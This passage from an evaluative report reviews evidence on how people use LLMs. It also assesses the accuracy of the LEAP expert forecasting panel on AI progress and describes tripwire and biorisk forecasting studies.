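Answers about productivity depended heavily on which question the team asked. It asked some people how productive they were compared with before they had LLMs, and others how productive they would be if they lost access to LLMs. The two sets of answers should match, since someone who is 25% more productive with a tool would fall to 80% (1 / 1.25) of their current productivity without it.

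| Group | Gain compared with before | Productivity expected without LLMs | Gain this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public, work or study | 3% | 93% of current level | 7.5% |
| Tech workers | 22% | 88% of current level | 14% |

Rewording the question more than doubled the gain for one group and cut it by over a third for the other. Despite their faults, the trials are better evidence about speed.

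### A database of 94,000 cases

The three professors who led the database project all coauthored its paper. *REALM* (Cheng, Ghate and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of over 94,000 cases from June 2020 to December 2024, about 15,000 from Reddit and 79,000 from news articles.

The team searched for posts and articles that mentioned an LLM by name. Two experts labelled 2,000 of these by hand, and the team used them to train a small language model to find descriptions of actual or possible uses. GPT-4o-mini then summarised each case and assigned it to one or more of 14 kinds of use and 14 groups of occupations, reassessing any low-confidence labels. For Reddit posts, its input also included the top five comments.

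The categories of use come from an existing taxonomy that classifies AI by the user's goal. They include creating content, decision-making, detection, prediction, process automation and controlling vehicles. The most common uses were creating content, including code, and combining or summarising content. Decision-making, digital assistance and process automation grew substantially. Legal work, sales, farming and transport appeared less often.

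The labels are useful for browsing but too rough for fine comparisons. In a test set of 1,000 cases, about a third of those GPT-4o-mini labelled as process automation were mislabelled. The database also counts "potential" uses, such as an advertisement for a product that nobody has used yet. Cheng and colleagues interpret the growth in decision-making and automation as a sign that people were coming to trust LLMs. But 84% of the cases are news articles, so the growth could just as well mean that companies were announcing more products.

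Even a database without advertisements would be misleading about how common each use is, because people choose what to post. Suppose there are 1,000 LLM users who behave like those in the survey of the general public, so 610 use LLMs for search and 110 for automation. Hardly anyone posts about looking up a recipe, so say that 1% of the searchers write about it. Automating part of your job makes a better story, so say 10% of the automators do:

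| | People who do it | Share who post | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 610 | 1% | 6 |
| Automation | 110 | 10% | 11 |

Search is more than five times as common as automation, but someone counting posts would conclude that automation was nearly twice as common as search. Collecting more posts wouldn't correct the error. A million users would write 6,100 posts about search and 11,000 about automation, which would only make the wrong answer look more certain. A random sample of 1,000 users would estimate automation at 11%, give or take about two points.

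A researcher would need to know how often each kind of user posts to correct the counts, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lack these rates. The 11 automation posts could show how people automate their work and what goes wrong, details that are missing from a survey percentage.

Open Philanthropy wanted a collection like this mainly to find patterns in what LLMs do well and badly. The database labels each case by use and occupation but not by whether the model succeeded, so researchers have to read the posts to find failures.

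### Usage logs from the companies

AI companies can see what their customers do, including routine searches that people don't post about. They soon published analyses based on far more data than either funded project had.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and match them to tasks in O\*NET, a US database of occupations. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of use in August 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed a representative sample of consumer conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. About 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Programming made up a relatively small share of these conversations. Practical guidance made up about 29%, and information seeking and writing each made up about 24%, according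 to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

Programming is a large part of use in Claude's logs and a small part in ChatGPT's, because the two products attract different people. Each company's logs are accurate about its own product but can mislead about LLM use in general. Outsiders can also gather conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title, analysed conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It used OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories to allow direct comparison with their results. Donors are volunteers, so self-selection is still a problem, though a milder one.

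Logs are also the best source on agents, which Open Philanthropy's staff cared about most and the funded surveys barely covered. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares how people produce blog posts and articles in the company's chat products and in Claude Code, its programming agent. The median chat conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. A survey that only asked both groups whether they use AI for writing would not show this difference.

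### National surveys of work

Logs can't show how many people never use AI, so researchers also need surveys of the whole workforce. By 2026, several were running regularly. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on a panel that Gallup recruits by random sampling, which Open Philanthropy had found missing in 2023. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily.

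The threshold for counting someone as an AI user affects the results more than the choice of pollster. "Half of workers use AI" and "one in six workers uses AI" are both fair summaries of this survey. Other surveys give broadly similar figures. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults under 65 used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, according to the GenAI Adoption Tracker. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a two-year study, in which Gallup also took part, that put use at least once a week at 28%. This is slightly below Gallup's 32% for a stricter threshold, perhaps because some of the study's data are older. Surveys of firms, such as the Census Bureau's, aren't comparable with any of these because they can give a firm with three staff as much weight as one with thousands.

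The tracker's most useful figures for judging economic impact are its estimates that workers spent 6.3% of all working hours using generative AI and saved time equal to 2.2% of those hours. If users work average hours, each one spends about five and a half hours of a 40-hour week using it and saves about two hours. If all the saved time went into extra output, the country would produce a little over 2% more. But the 2.2% figure depends on people's own estimates of the time they saved, and such estimates proved unreliable in the trials.

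### Where reports and logs disagree

People's accounts of how they use LLMs mostly match the logs. Search, explanation and writing were the most common uses in both of Rethink Priorities' surveys, and ChatGPT's three main categories are similar. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that writing, editing and research were the most common uses at work in Gallup's poll from the second quarter of 2026. Writing is also the largest category of work-related messages to ChatGPT, at about 40%. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort they make.

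The sources also show that much of the use is unrelated to work. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports an Elon University survey in which 51% of LLM users said their main purpose was personal, informal learning and 24% said it was work. In ChatGPT's logs, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. A forecaster who treated ChatGPT's growth as growth in workplace AI would have greatly overestimated workplace use.

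Some surveys and logs appear to conflict because surveys count people, while logs count messages or conversations. A programmer who sends 200 messages counts once in a survey and 200 times in a log of messages. If 61% of users search with LLMs but only 24% of ChatGPT conversations are for finding information, both figures can be right, because most people use LLMs for several tasks and some do one of those tasks far more often than the others.

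The figures for automation are the most confusing. Only 11% of LLM users in the general public reported automating tasks, and Rethink Priorities thought even that was too high. Appel and colleagues classified 49% of Claude conversations as automation. They included any conversation in which someone hands over a complete task with little discussion, such as translating a document, even if the person pastes in the text and reads the result. Their figure also depends on which model classifies the conversations, since an older version of Claude labelled 45% of the same data as automation.

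Survey reports and usage logs do differ in one case. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 people's answers to records of their use. Their estimates were consistently higher than the share of tasks for which Anthropic had observed people in their occupations using Claude. The respondents may have been overconfident, but the gap could also exist because Claude's logs leave out work done with other companies' models and because people don't hand over everything that an AI could do.

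The respondents were also unusual. About 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Linking answers to logs solves the problem of faulty memory, but it can't show how people who don't use Claude would have answered.

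## The expert panel on AI progress

For forecasts, the impacts call pointed to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, as well as superforecasters, who have a strong measured record of accurate predictions. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

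By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including four about tests of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
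| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One surprise proves little, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Four are stronger evidence of poor forecasting, but how strong depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the same advances in language models raised all four scores, so the implied chance could be as high as 2.3%, the figure for the Olympiad alone, which would still be a bad miss.

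Part of the explanation is that participants expected much less money to go into AI than Epoch AI did. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the two sets of forecasts. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. After five years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.7, and growth of 91% multiplies it by more than 25. Someone who expected 11% growth would reasonably have expected modest test scores.

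The participants were far too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

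### From a tournament to a panel

The tournament collected its forecasts in 2022, but the answers weren't known until years later. The institute's next project, known as LEAP, repeatedly questions the same group of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project and names Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls as its funders.

This is almost certainly the panel that Open Philanthropy paid for with its $1,071,000 grant. The recipient and the timing fit, and the grant's stated subjects (AI capabilities, adoption and economic impacts) are close to the panel's categories of question. Open Philanthropy also published a different description of the grant, with the same amount, in which the panel would forecast "potentially harmful AI capabilities and developmental benchmarks". The panel has covered the subjects in both descriptions, but its first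 three surveys were mainly about progress and adoption.

The grant can't have covered all of the panel's costs. The institute pays experts $166.67 per survey, superforecasters $83.33 and members of the public $8. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, so payments at those rates would total about $59,000. Twelve surveys of that size would cost $710,000 a year before prizes or salaries, while the grant provides $535,500 a year. In practice the surveys have been less frequent than monthly, with the first beginning in June 2025 and the eighth closing in May 2026.

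### Who the panellists are

Murphy and colleagues wanted the people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. They drew up lists of candidates in four fields:

- computer scientists, from the most-cited AI authors and the top-rated papers at leading conferences
- economists, from the most-cited work on AI and technology, an existing panel of prominent US economists, and conferences on AI
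- people in the AI industry, from contributors to frontier models and staff of well-funded companies
- policy researchers, from think tanks and similar institutions

They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others. At least one of the first three surveys was completed by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Twelve had appeared on the *TIME* lists, and 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

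The panel is distinguished, but only 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the four lists (7%) completed a survey. Respondents differed from invitees in at least two ways. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, where worry about AI is common, compared with 14% of invitees, and only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees.

The researchers corrected for this by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It adjusts people's weights for one characteristic at a time, such as age, continent or employer, and repeats the process until the weighted sample matches the target on all of them. After raking, 12% of the weighted sample had ties to effective altruism and 16% worked at a top lab. The typical forecast hardly changed, which suggests that imbalances in the measured characteristics had little effect on it. But people too busy for a 40-minute survey may know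 things that respondents with the same age and employer don't, and raking can't correct for that.

The panel has two comparison groups. Most of the 60 superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The roughly 1,400 members of the public came mainly from the institute's earlier studies, where they had been especially engaged, and the researchers weighted them to match the US population. These members of the public are probably more careful than typical poll respondents. The median time spent on each of the first three surveys was 29 minutes for the public, 44 for the experts and 90 for the superforecasters.

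### From a question to a score

Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions on a theme. The first three waves covered general progress, science, and adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth, on whether AI might speed up AI research. Later waves covered security, the economy, and robotics. The institute plans to repeat some questions every year to see whether individual panelists have changed their minds.

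A question is useful for scoring only if everyone will later agree on the answer, so the panel forecasts the percentage of US work hours that generative AI will assist by a given date, rather than whether AI will "transform work". The question comes with a description of how the institute will measure the percentage, the latest known figure and some background. The institute takes the answer from published data where possible. Otherwise, it plans to ask the panellists for their best estimate of the true value when the date arrives. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools because panellists had read it in opposite ways.

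For most quantities, panellists give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. They think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of being below the first, an even chance of being above or below the second, and a one-in-four chance of being above the third. The institute then takes the median of each number across the panel. For work hours in 2030, the results were 9%, 18% and 28%. When the institute writes that "the median expert" expects 18%, it means the panel's median answer rather than one particular person's, since a different panellist may be in the middle on each question.

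A range like 9% to 28% shows how unsure a typical expert is, but not how much experts disagree. To combine the two, the researchers fit a smooth probability distribution to each person's three numbers and then mix the distributions together. The spread of the mixture has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasters' means

Suppose one expert expects 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 15. The average variance within their forecasts is (25 + 225) / 2 = 125. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between them is 100. Uncertainty accounts for 125 / 225, or 56%, of the total, and disagreement accounts for the rest. Across all the panel's questions of this kind, the experts' split was almost even, at 49% and 51%. Asking more experts would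 make the average more precise, but it would not remove the uncertainty or the disagreement.

For questions about whether something will happen, the institute uses the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a panellist gives an event a 10% chance:

- if it happens, the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81
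- if it doesn't, the score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. The rule also rewards honesty. If a panellist believes the chance is 10% and says so, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. It rises to 0.10 if she exaggerates her confidence by answering 0% or hedges by answering 20%.

The rule for percentiles is similar but penalises errors unequally. The penalty is 0.75 times the gap if the outcome is above someone's 75th percentile, and 0.25 times the gap if it is below. Someone whose 75th percentile is 28% would lose 7.5 points if the outcome were 38% but only 2.5 if it were 18%, so she has a reason not to set the number too low. Prizes for accuracy could slightly weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that a large prize for the best score can tempt people to make extreme forecasts, because a cautious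 one rarely comes first.

### What the panellists expected

In the first three waves, between June and autumn 2025, experts expected large changes, and mostly larger ones than the public did:

| Outcome | Level shown or known then | Experts' median | Public's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by end of 2030 | 19% | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 2% | 18% | 10% |
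| US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles, 2030 | 0.27% | 20% | 12% |
| Papers in three sciences that engage with AI, 2030 | 3% | about 30% | about 21% |
| Sales of new US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | not given | 25% | 15% |

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which a doctoral student could spend days on. The three sciences are physics, materials science and medicine.

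Experts also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1%, and the public largely agreed. Experts expected yearly private investment in AI to double to $260 billion by 2030, and 15% of adults to use AI for companionship at least once a day. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027. These are seven famous math problems, of which people had solved only one. The probability rose to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and all the groups gave similar answers.

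The forecasts for employment were milder. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ran from a 4% fall to a 5% rise. The lower growth forecast doesn't necessarily reflect an expected effect of AI, because the experts weren't asked about causes, and someone who expected a recession would also have given a low number. None of the questions in the first three waves was about economic growth.

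Panellists compared the overall impact of AI in 2040 with that of past technologies, using a scale by the writer Nate Silver. Experts gave a 63% chance that AI would be at least a "technology of the century", like electricity, and a 32% chance that it would at least match a "technology of the millennium", like the printing press. The public gave 43% and 22%.

These gaps between the medians make the groups look further apart than they are. Murphy and colleagues compared 68 forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. Experts expected significantly more progress than the public in 71% of them and less in 21%. But if you picked one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert would predict faster progress only about 58% of the time.

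Superforecasters were closer to the experts. Their answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of these forecasts, and lower in most of the rest. For example, they expected driverless vehicles to provide only 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030. The exception was drug discovery, where they expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of new drugs in 2040, almost twice the experts' figure.

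The four kinds of expert barely differed. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between them were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. This is surprising because economists have a reputation as sceptics and AI company staff as enthusiasts. Most groups had around 70 people, so modest differences could have gone undetected, but a huge one would have shown up.

### A confusing question about fast progress

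The most criticized result concerned three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer by itself. The institute reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance and the "slow" one 28%. Contrary to the usual pattern, the public gave the rapid scenario a slightly higher chance than the experts did, at 26%.

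But panellists were estimating what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. That isn't quite a probability. Suppose a panellist is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" and everyone else will choose "moderate". Her answer for "rapid" is 25%, although she sees no chance that the panel as a whole will call progress rapid. The answer also doesn't measure how likely every part of the scenario is to come true, because panellists need only find it closer to reality than the other two.

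Readers raised these problems in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and one of them, titotal, published a full analysis. The institute revised the post and its report, which now give the chance that the world "most closely mirrors" the scenario. The new wording is clearer, but the 23% is still best read as an expected share of votes.

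The institute has also compared the panel with the heads of AI companies, who sounded much more confident. The panel gave rapid progress by 2030 about a one-in-four chance, whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025.

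### How the forecasts turned out

Few of the panel's questions have reached their dates, and those on driverless vehicles, drugs, electricity, investment and jobs all have first dates in 2027 or later. But some outcomes have already passed the forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compares several sets of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. His figures and the institute's give this picture:

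| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | Experts: 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts: 10% chance by end of 2027 | Apparently solved in September 2026, not yet formally validated |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026, well above the panel's average | 53% by end of 2025 |
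| Length of software task AI completes with 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All six errors are in the same direction or heading that way. The experts had the least time to go wrong on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which METR measures by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Before the survey closed, METR had tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and the record had doubled. In October, Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of the year looked on track.

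The most striking result is in mathematics. Todd reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. The median expert had given a 10% chance of such a result by a date 15 months later. If the problem is counted as solved, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, and Todd's own forecast of 7%, which he called "woefully off", gets 0.86. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 authors from top AI conferences, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

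Panellists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and would do so within a year or a year and a half. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored his claim or dismissed it as corporate hype. If OpenAI's solution holds up, Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve one first, but his timing was off by only a couple of months.

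Forecasters who gave low probabilities also pointed to the prize's rules, which require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. Several panellists thought this made the 2027 date almost impossible to meet, however good the AI. If the institute waits for the prize before counting the problem as solved, a 1% forecast for 2027 will score very well, even though it would have been a very poor guide to what AI could do.

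The error on work hours has a different cause. Murphy and colleagues had shown panellists a starting level of 2%, from an early version of a paper on AI use. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1% for November 2024. The forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 had looked like a doubling within about a year, but it implied almost no change from the revised figure. Panellists might have done well if they had started from that figure. Their forecast of 18% for 2030 now looks a little low too. Going from 5.7% to 18% in five years requires growth of 26% a year, and the rise from 4.1% to 5.7% was faster, although the 4.1% figure is very uncertain.

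In the fifth wave, the institute also asked the panel when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that the institute's summary left out important nuance from the full report. Good Judgment supplies the panel's superforecasters, so it has an interest in whether AI beats them. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute thought by July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on the test. Parity here means that the difference was too small to detect, so it is still unclear when AI will win.

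### Why were the forecasts for mathematics so low?

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

FrontierMath shows how much the second mistake matters. The best score was 1.03% in June 2024 and 19% when the first wave began a year later. One way to extend this trend is to add 18 points each year. The other is to extend the growth in the odds, meaning the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. The odds rose 22.5-fold that year, from about 0.0104 to 0.235. If they kept growing at that rate for another 15 months, they would reach 0.235 × 22.5^1.25 = 11.5, which corresponds to a score of 92%.

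| FrontierMath score | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in percentage points | 28% | 41% |
| Trend in odds | 53% | 92% |
| Actual | 40% | 94% |

The trend in odds matches September 2026 partly by luck. It uses only two data points, it was too high for the end of 2025, and the right curve is easy to choose once you know the answer. But the panel's forecast was lower than even that of the cautious method, which adds 18 points a year. That method gives 75% by the middle of 2028 and a perfect score by the end of 2029, while the median expert expected 75% at the end of 2030.

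The experts therefore expected progress to slow. Some wrote that the fastest gains were over, or that extra computing time for each answer wouldn't overcome the basic limits of language models. These were serious arguments in mid-2025, and the hardest problems on a benchmark are often the last to be solved. But arguments of this kind had already failed in the tournament, where extending the trend did better than individual judgment.

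Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a different survey, with forecasts for the end of 2025 only. The median forecast was about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. It was clearly wrong only on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where it was 20 points too low. Some respondents hadn't extended the trend, and others had thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. A small error in the rate of progress has little effect on a forecast over a few months but a large one over five years, so the same mistake could explain both results.

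### Tests of AI and effects on the world

Forecasters have done much better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on total output or employment by late 2026, and he finds there haven't been any. One expert on the panel argued in a written explanation that speeding up part of the economy makes the remaining bottlenecks a bigger constraint, and that there could be thousands of them. The software developers who wrote far more code with AI but released only slightly more software are a good example.

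It would be surprising if the panel were a decent guide to AI's effects after getting its capabilities badly wrong, because the effects depend on the capabilities. Its record could still be read that way.

"No large effect by 2026" was also an easy forecast, because employment and output rarely change much in 18 months. The harder forecasts, such as 2% growth in white-collar jobs by the end of 2030, came from people who also expected AI at that point to be much weaker than it already is. Some of them would presumably have given different numbers if they had known about the progress in mathematics and programming.

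Open Philanthropy had said it especially wanted conditional forecasts. Murphy and colleagues planned to ask for separate forecasts of employment growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. A forecast for the rapid scenario would stay useful even if the panel had misjudged how likely that scenario was.

### Did the institute ask the wrong people?

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that if a leader predicted something within six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months.

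Todd's assessment is too kind to some of the leaders. When Musk's date for AI to surpass any single human passed, the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Amodei warned that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. That period has not ended, but there is little sign of such a rise yet. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare, and several of them cover nearly the same thing. Still, he counts his own failures, and his ranking of experts above superforecasters matches the tournament's results on AI.

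A different mix of professions probably would not have improved the panel much, since economists and industry staff gave such similar answers. It is more worrying that several panellists skip questions because they have inside information. They are right to do so, but as a result, people who have seen unreleased models are missing from the forecasts they know most about.

The institute has answered some of these concerns. It accepts that tournament participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. Murphy and colleagues split the public participants by their accuracy in an earlier study to check whether careless answers explained the public's lower forecasts. Neither half consistently expected more progress than the other. They also plan to show panellists their past scores and study whether this improves their forecasts.

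In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040. Among panellists who answered both times, the average on Silver's ten-point scale rose slightly for experts, from 7.86 to 8.06, and for superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed.

The same wave included questions about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, expected this by 2050. Together, these figures imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050. In the ninth wave, experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

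It is hard to know how much the recent errors should count against such distant forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration, or whether things given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The panel should eventually supply more resolved forecasts. Murphy and colleagues hope to find out whether people who are accurate in the short run hold different views about the long run, so that policymakers would know whom to believe. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks of the coming century.

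## Forecasting which capabilities would be dangerous

The expert panel mostly forecasts how good AI will become and how widely people will use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's red-line and tripwire projects were about which new abilities should cause alarm. Both names refer to tests meant to show that an AI model has become dangerous enough to need a response. The $125,000 red-line grant dates from April 2024 (Good Ventures, *Forecasting Research Institute — Red-line Evaluations*, 2024), and the $358,850 tripwire grant dates from October 2024 (Good Ventures, *Forecasting Research Institute — Tripwire Capability Evaluations*, 2024).

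Neither project has a traceable publication of its own. In August 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute released a report on "conditional trees", a method for finding the forecasting questions whose answers would be most informative about AI risk. The report's subject and date fit the red-line project, but the institute may well have started the work earlier with other funding.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute's July 2025 study of AI and epidemics, is a better candidate for the work the second grant funded, though its summaries don't list a funder. The survey ran in the months before April 2025, which fits the tripwire grant well. But Open Philanthropy (2025) had also supported the institute since December 2022, and in February 2025 it added $10,080,000 over three years for work that included estimating existential risks and finding early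 warning signals.

The clearest link is a much smaller grant. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records $37,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how well a group of experts did on the virology test that became the study's best-known threshold. Open Philanthropy therefore almost certainly funded part of the evidence, and the tripwire grant probably funded some of the rest.

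### From a vague danger to a number

Nobody can usefully forecast whether "AI will help terrorists", because people would disagree about whether it had happened. The method breaks the worry into questions with clearer answers:

1. What test result would show that a model had the dangerous ability?
2. When will a model achieve that result?
3. How likely is the harm if a model achieves it, and how likely is it otherwise?

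*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) deals mainly with the first question. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, wanted tripwires for abilities that might arrive fairly soon, have a plausible route to harm and need difficult precautions. The abilities also had to threaten very high damage, for example by creating a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion. His six candidates covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and the automation of AI research.

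Karnofsky also wanted each tripwire to be specific enough to suggest a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could realistically run. For weapons, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task of similar difficulty. Most existing tests were far easier, so a model that passed one might still not be dangerous, although a model that failed one probably wasn't. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, companies whose models his tripwires would restrict.

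The third question calls for a conditional forecast. If H is the harm and C is the test result, then

P(H | C) = P(H and C) / P(C)

This is the share of the futures containing C that also contain H. Suppose a forecaster imagines 1,000 equally likely futures:

| | Models pass the test | Models don't pass | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of futures | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Futures with the harm | 2 | 3 | 5 |
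| Probability of harm | 2% | 0.33% | 0.5% |

The harm is six times as likely in futures where models pass the test as in those where they don't. Dividing the 2% by the overall 0.5% gives only a factor of four, because the overall figure includes the futures where models pass.

A conditional forecasting question has to define its condition as precisely as the harm. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) gives an example about a future OpenAI model. The harm is a biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause. The condition is that OpenAI releases the model for general use before June 2028 without stronger biosecurity safeguards. If the question didn't mention safeguards, two forecasters who agreed about the danger could still give different probabilities because one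 assumed better protection.

### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

In the July 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then repeated the forecast under thirteen assumptions about what AI would be able to do by early 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' main results:

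| Assumption | Experts' median for 2028 | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% | 1.3 |

The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems with laboratory experiments. The top forecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. On social media, the institute summarised the results as a two- to fivefold increase in risk from recent AI capabilities.

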